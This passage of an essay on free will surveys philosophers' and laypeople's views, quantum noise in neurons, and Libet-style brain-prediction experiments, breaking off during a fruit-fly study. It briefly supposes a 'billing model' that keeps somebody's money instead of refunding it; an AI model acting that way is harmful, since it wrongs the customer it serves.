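In 2020, David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed about 1,800 philosophers, most of them at universities in English-speaking countries. Of those who answered the question about free will, almost 60 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, about 19 per cent libertarianism and about 11 per cent no free will. Anyone who says that a deterministic machine obviously can't have free will is disagreeing with most of these philosophers. That is a reason for caution, but the majority could be wrong. They also may not accept List's theory, since many compatibilists don't think that free will requires alternatives.

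The results of public surveys depend heavily on what researchers ask. Eddy Nahmias and colleagues (2005) gave students at Florida State University a story about a supercomputer that has all the laws of nature and the exact state of the world as data. Twenty years before a man called Jeremy is born, it correctly deduces that he will rob a bank on a certain day. About three quarters of the students said Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will.

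Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe (2007) got a different result from students at the University of Utah. They described a "Universe A", in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. When they asked whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86 per cent said no. Other students read that a man in Universe A kills his wife and three children to be with his secretary, and 72 per cent of them said he was fully morally responsible. Nichols and Knobe suggested that strong emotions distort people's judgement about the murderer. Alternatively, people may understand responsibility better when they have a particular person to think about.

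Nahmias and Dylan Murray later offered another explanation. In their surveys, most of the people who thought that determinism ruled out free will and responsibility also agreed that in a determined universe, what people want or decide has no effect on what they do, which is fatalism rather than determinism. In Noema's *The Nature Of Free Will In The Age Of AI*, the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi similarly says that her students lose the sense that their choices are their own after a lesson on Newton's laws. David Rose and Nichols replied that the confusion may result from the belief that determinism rules out free will, rather than cause it. People may first conclude that nobody in such a universe really decides anything, and then agree that decisions have no effect.

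More recently, *Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism* (Carstensen et al., 2025) reported that people see determinism as ruling out free will whether or not they think the mind is physical. List cites the paper as evidence that ordinary people think of a free choice as a fork in the road, which supports his decision to require alternative possibilities. It may not support his account of those possibilities, because people who say that determinism rules out free will could be denying that a fork at the level of choices is enough. Verschure reports that in many cultures the everyday idea of free will comes down to being able to choose, doing what one wants and not being coerced, none of which refers to determinism.

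Such surveys can show what people mean by "free will", which matters for List and Martela because they say they are describing the ordinary idea. The surveys can't show whether brains are deterministic or whether a program has goals, and neither can surveys of opinions about machines. Aníbal Astobiza (2024) surveyed such opinions in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, and List takes the answers to be broadly negative. People may think that machines lack free will because they are deterministic, because they are not conscious or because they are not alive, and a "no" doesn't distinguish between these reasons. But these opinions will affect whom people blame when the billing model keeps somebody's money, and whether they think to check what it was trying to do.

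## Whether chance at the quantum scale can change a human decision

People who reply that human brains are deterministic "apart from quantum effects" usually assume that those effects are too small to matter. Whether they are right depends on which effects they mean. One claim is that the brain computes with quantum states, which would have to stay intact long enough to be used in thinking. Another is that quantum chance shifts a few molecules and the nervous system amplifies the shift into ordinary neural noise, the variation in nerve cell activity that the stimulus or task does not explain. There is strong evidence against quantum computation in the brain, but that evidence does not count against amplified noise, which doesn't need a quantum state to last.

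### Quantum states in a warm brain

A quantum particle can be in a superposition, a combination of states such as being inside a cell and being outside it. Contact with the surroundings destroys superpositions, a process physicists call decoherence. For example, when a water molecule bounces off an ion, it carries away information about where the ion is, and the ion then behaves as if it were in one place or the other, with some probability of each. Quantum computers work by manipulating superpositions, so engineers cool and shield them to reduce decoherence.

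Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly it would happen in a nerve cell. A cell fires when sodium ions, typically about a million of them, rush in through its membrane. If the cell were in a superposition of firing and not firing, each of these ions would be in a superposition of two positions about 10 nanometres apart. One collision is enough to locate an ion to within about 0.03 nanometres, and an ion in the brain's salty water collides with something about every 10⁻¹⁴ seconds. Locating any one of the ions reveals whether the cell fired, so with a million ions the superposition disappears a million times faster:

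10⁻¹⁴ s ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁻²⁰ s

A neuron takes up to a thousandth of a second to fire, and thought and speech take longer. Even a single ion would stay in superposition for only 10⁻¹⁴ seconds, so the exact size of the cell hardly matters. Tegmark suspected that people who expected the brain to protect its quantum states had confused losing coherence with losing energy. A grain of dust barely slows when it hits one water molecule, but it loses coherence because the collision reveals where it is.

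*Revisiting the Quantum Brain Hypothesis* (Jedlicka, 2017) quotes a related objection from the neuroscientist Christof Koch and the physicist Klaus Hepp. Nerve cells communicate by releasing chemicals and by electrical pulses called spikes, and each process involves thousands of ions or molecules. Both processes would destroy any coherent quantum state, so a cell either spikes at a given moment or does not. Any quantum computer inside the cell would have to pass on its results by these ordinary means.

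Penrose and Hameroff placed their quantum process in microtubules, protein tubes that help a cell keep its shape. Tegmark calculated a decoherence time of 10⁻¹³ seconds for these tubes. In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński accepted his result for whole nerve cells but replied that he had analysed the wrong model of a microtubule. He had modelled an electrical disturbance in two places at once, at least 24 nanometres apart, the width of the tube. In the Penrose-Hameroff theory, the two versions of a protein differ by only about the width of an atomic nucleus, some ten million times less. In Tegmark's formula, halving the separation doubles the decoherence time. With this and other corrections, Hagan and colleagues calculated a time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They added that ordered water and a protein gel around the tubes might extend it to between a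 hundredth and a tenth of a second, long enough to be relevant to a nerve cell's activity.

They also noticed that Tegmark's formula makes coherence last longer at higher temperatures, which is the opposite of what experimenters find. This is a fair criticism, but the longest times in their reply depend on protection that nobody has shown to exist. *Quantum Models of Mind* gives different coherence times, 10⁻⁹ seconds for a microtubule disturbed by ions and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds in a model based on electric dipoles. The separation between the two versions of a protein in superposition is so tiny that they affect their surroundings almost identically. This might let the superposition survive, but it also makes it hard to see how the rest of the cell could respond to the difference.

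Experiments have since shown that warm, wet material doesn't rule out every delicate quantum effect. Jedlicka cites work on photosynthesis and on the magnetic sense of birds. There are also several recent results on microtubules:

- At room temperature, the amino acid tryptophan in microtubules shows superradiance, meaning that many molecules emit light together faster than they would separately. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* describes this finding, and *Engineering quantum optical responses of microtubules through tryptophan-network simulations and ultraviolet spectroscopy* (2026) studies the same networks further.
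- Two anaesthetics reduced the distance that absorbed light energy travels in a microtubule from 6.6 nanometres to 5.6 and 5.8, according to *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning*.
- Rats took longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic after receiving epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules.

Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, argues that such findings favour the Penrose-Hameroff theory. The findings do suggest that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, but microtubules also do ordinary work in a cell, and the rat experiment doesn't show that the drug acted on anything quantum. The energy in the second experiment travelled less than 8 nanometres, the length of one of the tube's building blocks. Superradiance concerns light that the tubes give off, and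 doesn't show that they perform a computation that affects when a cell fires. According to *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, there is still no evidence that microtubules stay coherent for long at body temperature, or that they process quantum information in a living brain. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, which is sympathetic to the theory, calls for direct measurements of the coherence.

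Even a successful measurement would not show that human decisions involve chance, because Penrose thinks that the collapse in microtubules follows a non-computable law.

### How collisions amplify quantum uncertainty

Decoherence does not eliminate chance. After a collision, the ion is on one side of the membrane or the other, and on the standard reading of quantum mechanics, nothing beforehand determined which side. The collisions that destroy superpositions can also make quantum uncertainty grow. Tegmark's calculation shows that brains don't work like quantum computers, but it doesn't show that they are deterministic.

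Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, estimated how fast this happens. They treated a fluid as a crowd of hard balls with radius r, mass m and average speed v, which travel an average distance l between collisions. Quantum mechanics does not allow a ball to have both an exact position and an exact sideways speed. If its position is very precise, it drifts sideways by an uncertain amount before the next collision. If its sideways speed is very precise, its starting position is uncertain. The best compromise still leaves some uncertainty, Δb, about how squarely two balls will meet:

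Δb = 2√(ħl / mv)

Here ħ is a constant of nature, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ in standard units. A ball that strikes slightly further to one side leaves at a slightly different angle, and by the next collision this has become a larger error in position. Each collision multiplies the error by 1 + 2l/r, so after n collisions it is

Δbₙ = Δb(1 + 2l/r)ⁿ

When the error reaches r, quantum uncertainty affects which ball comes next in the chain of collisions. Setting Δbₙ equal to r and solving for n gives the number of collisions this takes:

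n = log(r/Δb) / log(1 + 2l/r)

A billiard ball has a radius of about 2.9 centimetres and a mass of 160 grams. Suppose it moves at one metre per second and travels a metre between collisions. Then Δb is 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, much less than the width of a proton. But each collision multiplies it by 70, so after seven collisions the uncertainty is about 0.4 millimetres, and after eight it is about 3 centimetres, the radius of the ball. Albrecht and Phillips did the same calculation for bumper cars, air and water:

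| System | Uncertainty at the first collision | Growth per collision | Collisions needed (n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bumper cars | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ m | 5 times | 25 |
| Billiard balls | 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ m | 70 times | 8 |
| Water at body temperature | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ m | 4.6 times | 0.6 |
| Air | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ m | about 4,300 times | −0.3 |

A number below 1 means the formula has broken down because quantum uncertainty dominates from the start. In air, the initial uncertainty is already about 18 times the radius of a molecule. Albrecht and Phillips conclude that all randomness in air and water comes from quantum physics.

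The figure of 0.6 is rough, because water molecules are not hard balls and are never far apart in a liquid, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it. At the speed and spacing that Albrecht and Phillips assume, a water molecule has nearly a trillion collisions a second, so even if quantum uncertainty took fifty collisions to dominate, it would do so in less than a billionth of a second. Others had reached similar conclusions about fluids as early as 1959, as Albrecht acknowledges on UC Davis' *Origin of Probabilities* page. He and Phillips added an argument that the same chance affects everyday events.

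Their main example is a coin toss. Water molecules jostle the proteins that form ion channels, the pores through which ions enter and leave a nerve cell. This changes how many channels are open at a given moment, so the timing of nerve signals varies by about a millisecond, and the person flips and catches the coin slightly early or late. In the example, the hand moves upwards at 5 metres per second and the flick adds another 5. A one-millisecond error in either the flip or the catch changes the coin's time in the air by half a millisecond, and the two errors together typically change it by 0.7 milliseconds. The coin spins about 640 times a second, so this adds or removes about half a turn, which is enough to turn heads into tails or tails into heads.

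This step is weaker than the one about water. It assumes a coin one centimetre across, struck at its edge, which gives a much faster spin than a thumb normally does. At 40 turns a second, the same timing error would change how far the coin turns by only about a thirtieth of a turn. Albrecht and Phillips call their estimate a plausibility argument and admit that it leaves things out.

They also discuss a possible counterexample from the physicist Sean Carroll, a bet on the millionth digit of π, which no quantum event can change. Albrecht and Phillips reply that the chance in such a bet comes from how somebody picks the digit to bet on, and that nerve cells may determine that choice. They say the same about a person who picks the seed for a random-number generator. If an engineer made up the seeded model's seed, the model's choice between "refund" and "keep" might depend partly on quantum chance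 in her brain, although the seed would fix everything afterwards.

### Noise in a single nerve cell

Ion channels open and close abruptly. Braun (2021), in *Stochasticity Versus Determinacy in Neurobiology*, explains that the voltage across the membrane sets only the probability that a channel is open. That probability is α/(α + β), where α is the rate at which closed channels open and β is the rate at which open ones close. No one has found a rule for when a particular channel will switch.

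Much of this noise averages out. Suppose each channel is open half the time, independently of the others. Out of 100 channels, about 50 will be open, give or take 5, which is 5 per cent of the total. Out of a million, about 500,000 will be open, give or take 500, which is only 0.05 per cent. In general, the relative size of the noise falls with the square root of the number of channels. This averaging is the main reason for thinking that chance among molecules makes no difference to a whole brain.

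But averaging cancels noise less effectively when a cell is close to the voltage at which it fires. Braun's example is the electrical sense organs of sharks. The voltage in these cells rises and falls regularly and almost reaches the threshold at each peak, so a little noise determines whether the cell fires at that peak or a later one. A very weak signal from prey can then change how often the cell fires. Evolution seems to have kept these cells in a state where noise matters.

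Braun attributes the channels' random switching to heat, because it varies strongly with temperature, and says there is no need to look for a quantum source. Albrecht and Phillips would agree that heat causes the switching, but they trace the random motion of warm water to quantum uncertainty. So neuroscientists who describe neural noise as thermal rather than quantum are not necessarily denying that it has a quantum origin.

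More noise comes from synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. When a spike reaches a synapse, the cell may or may not release the chemical transmitter that passes the signal on. According to *Noisy Synaptic Conductance*, the probability of release in the brain is between 0.2 and 0.8. The receiving cell's response to a release also varies.

By comparison, a cell can turn a given input into spikes very reliably. Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, tested cells in slices of rat brain, using drugs to block signals from other cells. They injected the same electric current repeatedly and compared the times of the spikes. When the current was constant for 0.9 seconds, the timing of the first spike had a standard deviation of 0.6 milliseconds across trials, but the errors accumulated, and by the last spike it was 31 milliseconds. They then used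 a current that fluctuated as the input from other cells does, with the same fluctuations on every trial. In the most reliable recordings, nearly all the spikes fell into clusters with a standard deviation of less than a millisecond, even at the end of the trial.

The likely reason is that a constant current keeps the cell's voltage near the threshold for a long time, so a little noise can change when it spikes. A sharp rise in the current takes the cell past the threshold quickly. *Reproducibility and variability in neural spike trains* (1997) reports the same contrast in a fly's visual neuron, which fired irregularly when the fly saw steady motion but much more reproducibly when the motion varied naturally. Neurons in living mammals can also be precise. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex* (2015), Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues recorded from mice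 as they touched things with their whiskers and found that the number of spikes after a touch often varied as little as was theoretically possible.

These experiments show that irregular firing can reflect an irregular input rather than noise. They don't show that the brain as a whole is reliable, because Mainen and Sejnowski had blocked the synapses, where the largest uncertainties seem to be. Reliable cells also fire unreliably at times. In *Multiple Spike Time Patterns Occur at Bifurcation Points of Membrane Potential Dynamics*, spike times stayed stable over a wide range of currents, but at certain values a small change in the current shifted them a lot.

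### One extra spike

How much noise in one cell affects the rest of the brain depends on how other cells respond to it. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) estimated from recordings in living rats that one extra spike in one cell causes about 28 extra spikes in the cells it connects to. If each of these caused 28 more, there would be almost 800 at the next step and about 22,000 at the one after. Inhibition keeps the total under control, but the cells may soon be firing in a different pattern than they would have without the extra spike. *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, a later study of awake mice, used light to trigger spikes in a single cell and found responses across a wide area of the surrounding network.

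If quantum chance determines whether one channel opens, and that channel determines whether a cell fires, the effect can spread quickly. London and colleagues calculated that this amplification adds meaningless voltage fluctuations of 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts to each cell. A brain that depended on the exact time of every spike could not compute reliably with so much noise, so they think the cortex mainly uses a rate code, in which the number of spikes from a group of cells carries the information. If they are right, chance could change the timing of nearly every spike in a group without changing what the group represents.

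Researchers disagree about whether the timing of spikes matters in the cortex. In the computer simulation in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, cells produce some precisely timed spikes in response to a stimulus even though the synapses are noisy. On either view, the cortex can respond reliably to a clear signal. A small disturbance may change the activity of thousands of cells without changing the person's behaviour.

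There is no direct evidence that quantum events affect what people do. Jedlicka, who thinks they probably affect brain activity, says the experiments are still missing. Koch, who opposed theories of quantum computation in the brain, has conceded that he cannot rule out chaos amplifying tiny quantum fluctuations enough to affect a choice.

### When noise can tip a decision

*Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making* (Rolls, 2012) describes a computer model of how this could happen. The model has 500 simulated nerve cells, including two groups of 40 that stand for the two possible decisions. The cells within a group excite one another, and each group indirectly inhibits the other. When evidence arrives, both groups become more active until one suppresses the other.

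In one set of trials, the network fired spontaneously for two seconds and then received equal evidence for the two decisions. Each group of simulated cells won about half the time. Because the cells fired at random moments, one group was usually slightly more active when the evidence arrived, and this gave it an advantage. Rolls and his colleague Gustavo Deco could use the activity before the evidence arrived to predict the winner on more than 68 per cent of trials.

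Suppose Ruth is weighing her reasons for refunding the money against her reasons for keeping it, and noise with a bell-shaped distribution adds to one side or the other. If the reasons are balanced, she keeps the money half the time. If the reasons for refunding it are stronger by one standard deviation of the noise, she keeps it about 16 per cent of the time. At three standard deviations, she keeps it about once in 740 decisions, and at five, about once in 3.5 million. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the noise in a moral decision. But they show why noise could often determine which of two similar cakes somebody picks and almost never determine whether an honest person steals.

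Small effects can still matter later. Noise might delay Ruth's walk home by a few seconds, so that she meets a friend who offers her a new job. The noise would then have changed what she has to decide about, without tipping any particular decision against her reasons. Quantum chance could also affect her from outside, such as through the weather, because quantum chance dominates the motion of air molecules.

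Rolls says that brain function is to some extent "non-deterministic", but by this he means that it varies from one trial to the next. Such variation doesn't show that the same complete state could have led to different results. His model illustrates the difference, because computer simulations normally get their randomness from a pseudo-random number generator. This noise is entirely determined, but it settles a choice between evenly matched options just as well as quantum noise would.

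### Weber's doubt

In *Indeterminism in Neurobiology* (2005), the philosopher Marcel Weber accepted that a single molecular event might change the outcome of a process in the nervous system. But he argued that this did not establish indeterminism, because it was unclear whether quantum uncertainty applies to such events. Biologists could not settle the question by studying ion channels without quantum mechanics either, because deterministic and indeterministic models can both account for how the channels behave. This resembles Suppes's claim that for some processes no number of observations will favour one kind of description over the other.

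*Spike-Based Population Coding and Working Memory* shows that a deterministic system can look random. Its simulated output cells fire according to a deterministic rule, but their spikes are almost as irregular as those of a cell that fires by chance, and the spike times differ from trial to trial. The irregularity continues even when the network receives no outside noise. Someone with only recordings of these cells might well conclude that they fired at random.

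Braun replies to this sort of doubt by pointing out that researchers have looked for regularities in the switching of ion channels, including the kind that deterministic chaos would produce, and have found none. This evidence is relevant because single channels are far simpler than networks and have fewer hidden influences. But it does not prove that the switching is random, since even a simple rule can be hard to infer from its results. Turing defied anyone to work out the rule of his short program at Manchester from its answers. A deterministic rule for a channel might also have to include the position of every nearby water molecule, which nobody can record.

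A better reply comes from physics. Albrecht and Phillips calculated what quantum mechanics implies for the water around the channels, rather than inferring indeterminism from the channels' behaviour. If their calculation is even roughly right, quantum uncertainty applies to the events Weber had in mind. The exact quantum fluctuations may still rarely affect whether a channel opens, but that would be surprising for something that heat switches on and off. Weber's first doubt therefore looks much less serious now. But if quantum mechanics is itself deterministic at a deeper level, the randomness is only apparent.

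### What quantum mechanics leaves open

Even if quantum uncertainty in water changed Ruth's decision, whether the decision was undetermined would depend on how one interprets quantum mechanics. The interpretations make the same predictions about everything a brain researcher could measure.

In Bohm's theory, the wavefunction and the exact positions of the particles in Ruth's brain and surroundings determine what she does. On this theory, the molecules seem to move at random only because nobody can know their positions more precisely than the usual quantum statistics allow.

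On the many-worlds view, which Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, the wavefunction develops into one branch in which Ruth refunds the money and another in which she keeps it. The laws of physics determine that both will happen, so the universe as a whole is deterministic, but neither is the only thing Ruth will do. In each branch she sees one result, which looks random to her. Tegmark assumes that the wavefunction always follows the Schrödinger equation, and says there is no experimental evidence that it doesn't. Hagan and colleagues object that Everett needed an extra assumption to explain why some results are more probable than others.

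Collapse theories are indeterministic. Giancarlo Ghirardi, Alberto Rimini and Tullio Weber published the best-known one in 1986. In their theory, each particle's wavefunction shrinks to a small random region about once every three hundred million years. A brain has so many particles that this would happen somewhere in it about a hundred billion times a second. Unlike the other two approaches, collapse theories predict slight departures from ordinary quantum mechanics. Experimenters have looked for these departures and not found them. Albrecht and Phillips say their argument works for some interpretations but not all.

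Norton's dome is an unusual case, but the physicist Nicolas Gisin has argued that classical physics in general need not be deterministic. On the usual view, each particle's position has infinitely many exact digits, and in a chaotic system the later digits eventually affect what happens. In the billiards example, a difference in roughly the fifteenth digit is enough to change which ball comes next after eight collisions. Gisin thinks that a finite region of space cannot contain infinite information, so the later digits don't exist at the start, and the future is undetermined until they do. His version of classical physics makes the same predictions as the usual one, so no experiment can favour either.

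### What "deterministic apart from quantum effects" can mean

The phrase is wrong if it means that quantum effects are too small to change a decision. The figures for water and for a single extra spike make it plausible that they sometimes do, especially when the reasons on each side are nearly equal. However, nobody has traced a quantum event to a choice. It is also uncertain whether quantum effects make human decisions undetermined, because Bohm's theory or the many-worlds view might be right.

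Leaving aside doubts like Gisin's about classical physics, nothing known about the brain suggests that the same complete state could lead to different decisions except through quantum chance, if quantum events really are a matter of chance. When the reasons on one side are much stronger, the decision would nearly always be the same whichever way that chance fell. A careful version of the reply would therefore be that people's decisions follow from the state of their brains and surroundings, except where the difference is made by physical chance, which nobody is known to be able to steer.

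## What experiments on prediction show about human choice

Nobody can record the complete state of a brain, but researchers can record part of its activity, or a person's earlier choices, and try to predict what the person will do next. Many of these predictions are not very accurate, and accuracy alone can't show whether a decision was determined. Some scientists and journalists still treat them as proof that people have no free will. Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues (2023) complain in *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* that these accounts are often uncritical.

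### Libet's clock

Before people move of their own accord, electrodes on the scalp pick up a slow change in voltage called the readiness potential. In the best-known experiment, described in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) tested whether this change starts before or after the conscious urge to move. They did not try to predict anything. Six students watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds and flexed their right fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. They then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. One student's recordings were mostly unusable, so the results come from five.

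Libet and his colleagues averaged the recordings over series of 40 movements. The readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge when students reported no planning, and about 800 milliseconds before it when they had planned some of the movements. The urge came roughly 200 milliseconds before the movement. Libet concluded that the brain starts such an act unconsciously, though he thought people could still veto it at the last moment.

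People are not very good at timing their own urges. In a 2018 replication that Triggiani and colleagues discuss, the average reported urge came 105 milliseconds later than in Libet's study, perhaps because the participants had not practised by timing faint pulses to the skin. Asking about an "urge" rather than an "intention" also changes the answers slightly. These errors are too small to account for the gap between the start of the readiness potential and the reported urge, and later studies have generally confirmed that the readiness potential starts first.

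The meaning of the readiness potential is less clear. People counting down from 3,521 in threes sometimes moved a finger without noticing, and a smaller readiness potential preceded those movements too. Libet's computer stored only the recording around each movement, including the 1.4 seconds before it, so the experiment could not show how often the same build-up occurs without a movement following. Anyone predicting movements from the build-up would need to know that.

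### Predicting left or right from a brain scan

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008) used brain activity to predict which of two buttons people would press. Participants lay in a scanner that tracks blood oxygen and watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed a button with their left or right index finger, then indicated which letter had been on the screen when they decided. The team tested 36 people beforehand, scanned 14 who pressed both buttons about equally often, and analysed the results of 12. They trained a computer program to distinguish the brain activity that came before left presses from the activity that came before right presses, then used it to predict presses that were not in the training data.

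Activity at the very front of the brain predicted the choice 7 seconds before the reported decision. Blood flow lags behind nerve activity, so the researchers put the true figure at up to 10 seconds. The early predictions were right about 60 per cent of the time, and *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* gives a range of 55 to 60 per cent. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner and analysed 11 people. Their program predicted choices better than chance from about 7.5 seconds before the decision, but its accuracy never exceeded 57 per cent.

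Information theory gives a way to measure how little this is. Someone who knows nothing about an even choice between left and right lacks exactly 1 bit of information. If a guess is right with probability p, and errors are equally common in both directions, it supplies

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

For p = 0.6, this is 1 − 0.442 − 0.529, or about 0.03 bits, so the scan supplied about 3 per cent of the information needed to predict the choice with certainty. For p = 0.57, it is 0.014 bits.

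A result of 60 per cent is consistent with two different explanations. The early activity might settle the choice, but the scanner measures it imprecisely. Or the activity might make one option slightly more likely, with the decision coming later. In a press release on the news service idw, the researchers said they had not established where the final decision is made, or whether people can still reverse what the early activity has prepared.

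A simpler method may also reach 60 per cent. People are bad at behaving randomly, and Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska reported in 2012 that a program could reach similar accuracy in such tasks using only a person's previous choice. A trace of the last choice in the brain might therefore help to predict the next one. Bode and colleagues found signs of a non-random order in only one of 110 runs, but a run had only about 11 presses, and they acknowledge that such a short test reveals little. Soon and colleagues point out that their predictions at first improved as more time passed since the previous press, whereas a fading trace should have made them worse. That is a good reply, though a person's habit of alternating could also affect how the next choice forms.

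Other teams have applied the method to choices that involve no movement. *Free Will and Neuroscience* describes an experiment in which people chose between two arithmetical operations, and brain scans predicted their choice a few seconds ahead. In *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement*, Koenig-Robert and Pearson (2019) asked people to choose which of two pictures to imagine and found information about the choice in brain activity up to 11 seconds beforehand. Activity in the visual cortex before the decision also predicted how vivid the image would be. The researchers suggest that a faint image arises spontaneously and influences which picture the person chooses.

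### Recordings from single neurons

Electrodes inside the brain give a much clearer signal. Itzhak Fried, Roy Mukamel and Gabriel Kreiman (2011) recorded 1,019 neurons in twelve patients who had electrodes implanted because of epilepsy. The patients pressed a button when they liked and used a clock like Libet's to report when they felt the urge. Many neurons gradually became more or less active over the 1.5 seconds before the reported urge. A program using 256 neurons from an area involved in preparing movements could detect the coming decision 700 milliseconds before the reported urge with more than 80 per cent accuracy.

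This supplies about 0.28 bits, nearly ten times as much as the brain scans, but the task was different. The program had to detect whether a decision to move was close, by comparing current activity with earlier activity, rather than predict which of two things the person would do. The 256 neurons also came from different patients, so no one person's decision was predicted from all of them. *Selection and inhibition mechanisms for human voluntary action decisions* reports that when patients chose a hand, neurons on the opposite side of the brain, which controls that hand, increased their firing more. The decision seems to form gradually, and prediction gets easier as it does.

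### Schurger's explanation of the readiness potential

Aaron Schurger, Jacobo Sitt and Stanislas Dehaene argued in 2012 that the gradual rise Libet saw need not reflect an early decision. In their model, x stands for the level of activity that pushes a person towards moving. In each short interval Δt it changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt.

I is a weak, steady push, which comes from having agreed to move at some point, and kx is a leak that lowers x faster the higher it gets. The noise is ξ, a new random number at each step, multiplied by c, which sets its size. The person moves when x reaches a threshold. Without noise, x would settle at I/k, where the push and the leak balance. If I is 0.1, k is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3 (made-up figures), x would settle at 0.2 and the person would never move. With noise, x fluctuates around 0.2 and eventually reaches 0.3.

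Suppose a researcher lines up forty of these crossings and averages the activity before them, as Libet did. Just before a crossing, x is close to 0.3. A little earlier it is usually still fairly high, because it changes gradually. Several seconds earlier it could be anywhere in its usual range, so the average is near 0.2. The averaged curve therefore rises smoothly towards the movement, even though no preparation for the movement began in the individual trials when the curve started to rise. On this account, the decision happens when x crosses the threshold, which is close to when people say they felt the urge.

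The team tested this by interrupting people with a click at unpredictable times and asking them to press as fast as they could. The press should come sooner if x was already high. The fastest responses followed a slight build-up that began before the click, even though nobody could have been preparing for the click. In *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (2018), Schurger made the model more realistic by using noise that drifts slowly, as noise in the nervous system does.

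The model makes Libet's result much weaker evidence for an early unconscious decision, but it doesn't show that chance decides when people move. ξ stands for whatever makes the activity fluctuate, which could be a deterministic process. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, argue that the evidence for random fluctuations is only indirect, and that a model with a deterministic build-up can explain the data in a similar way. They add that the steady push contributes more than the noise. In the example above, the push takes x two thirds of the way to the threshold.

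Other findings suggest that some preparation does take place. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (2018), Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues let people skip a long wait for a visual target, either when they chose or when told to. Their brain activity varied less from trial to trial as a skip approached, especially when they had chosen the moment themselves. The model could reproduce this only if its noise shrank before a voluntary action. In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* (2022), Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues could predict a mouse's lever pulls 3 to 5 seconds in advance.

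The readiness potential, a build-up of brain activity before a movement, can help predict the movement without making it inevitable. In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues used a computer to show people a stop signal when it detected this build-up. People could still cancel the movement if the signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before it would have begun. *Free will beyond confusion*, published in 2026, makes a similar point about Libet's work, that starting to prepare a movement does not always lead to making it. Researchers still disagree about the readiness potential, but its onset is no longer good evidence that the brain has already decided.

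### Choices that matter

In most of these experiments, people made arbitrary choices that had no consequences. Uri Maoz, Gideon Yaffe, Christof Koch and Liad Mudrik (2019) compared arbitrary choices with ones that mattered. Eighteen people pressed a button to choose between two charities. In some trials, their choice affected which charity could receive $1,000. In others, both charities stood to receive $500 whichever button they pressed. The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent or nearly absent before the ones that mattered.

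Ruth's decision about the refund is much more like choosing a charity than flexing a wrist. If the charity result holds up in larger studies, Libet's experiment may reveal little about decisions like hers. Something in her brain could still determine what she does, because the electrodes measured only certain signals, and her reasons must have some physical basis too. Someone who knows her values may even find her choice easier to predict than a wrist movement.

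Researchers have begun to study more complicated voluntary actions. In *Voluntary action as problem-solving*, Seghezzi, Yon and Haggard (2025) point out that many problems have several solutions, so people need both intelligence and will to choose among them. Experiments with such problems resemble ordinary decisions more than button-press experiments do, but they also require a prediction program to distinguish many more outcomes.

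### Asking the same question twice

People sometimes choose differently when they face the same choice again, which might suggest that chance plays a part. John Hey and Chris Orme (1994) asked 80 people to choose between two gambles in each of 100 questions, then repeated all the questions on another day. About a quarter of the answers changed. In a similar experiment by Colin Camerer (1989), nearly a third of people reversed a choice that he repeated.

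A reversal rate also limits how well anyone can predict choices from the questions and people's lasting preferences. If someone chooses option A with probability p each time, independently, her answers to the same question asked twice will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). If that is 0.25, p is about 0.85 or 0.15, so always predicting her favourite option will be right about 85 per cent of the time. But p varies between real questions. If half of them are toss-ups and she always answers the other half the same way, the reversal rate is also 25 per cent, but the best possible accuracy is only 75 per cent.

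When a person answers the same question differently on two occasions, an observer could reliably predict both answers only by knowing something that differed between the occasions. Many things usually do, such as her mood, what she ate for lunch, or what she remembers of her first answer. Some people also change their answers deliberately. Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) told participants that they would face the same question three times in a row, and about seven in ten still varied their answers at least once, mostly when neither option was clearly better. Some also paid to have a coin toss decide. So reversals show that the question and a person's stable tastes don't determine her choice, but her complete state at the time still might.

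### Fruit flies with nothing to see

Researchers can control the input much more tightly in experiments on animals. Alexander Maye, Björn Brembs and colleagues (2007) attached fruit flies to a device that measured how hard they tried to turn, and surrounded them with plain white walls. Nothing in view changed, but the flies kept trying to turn left and right.

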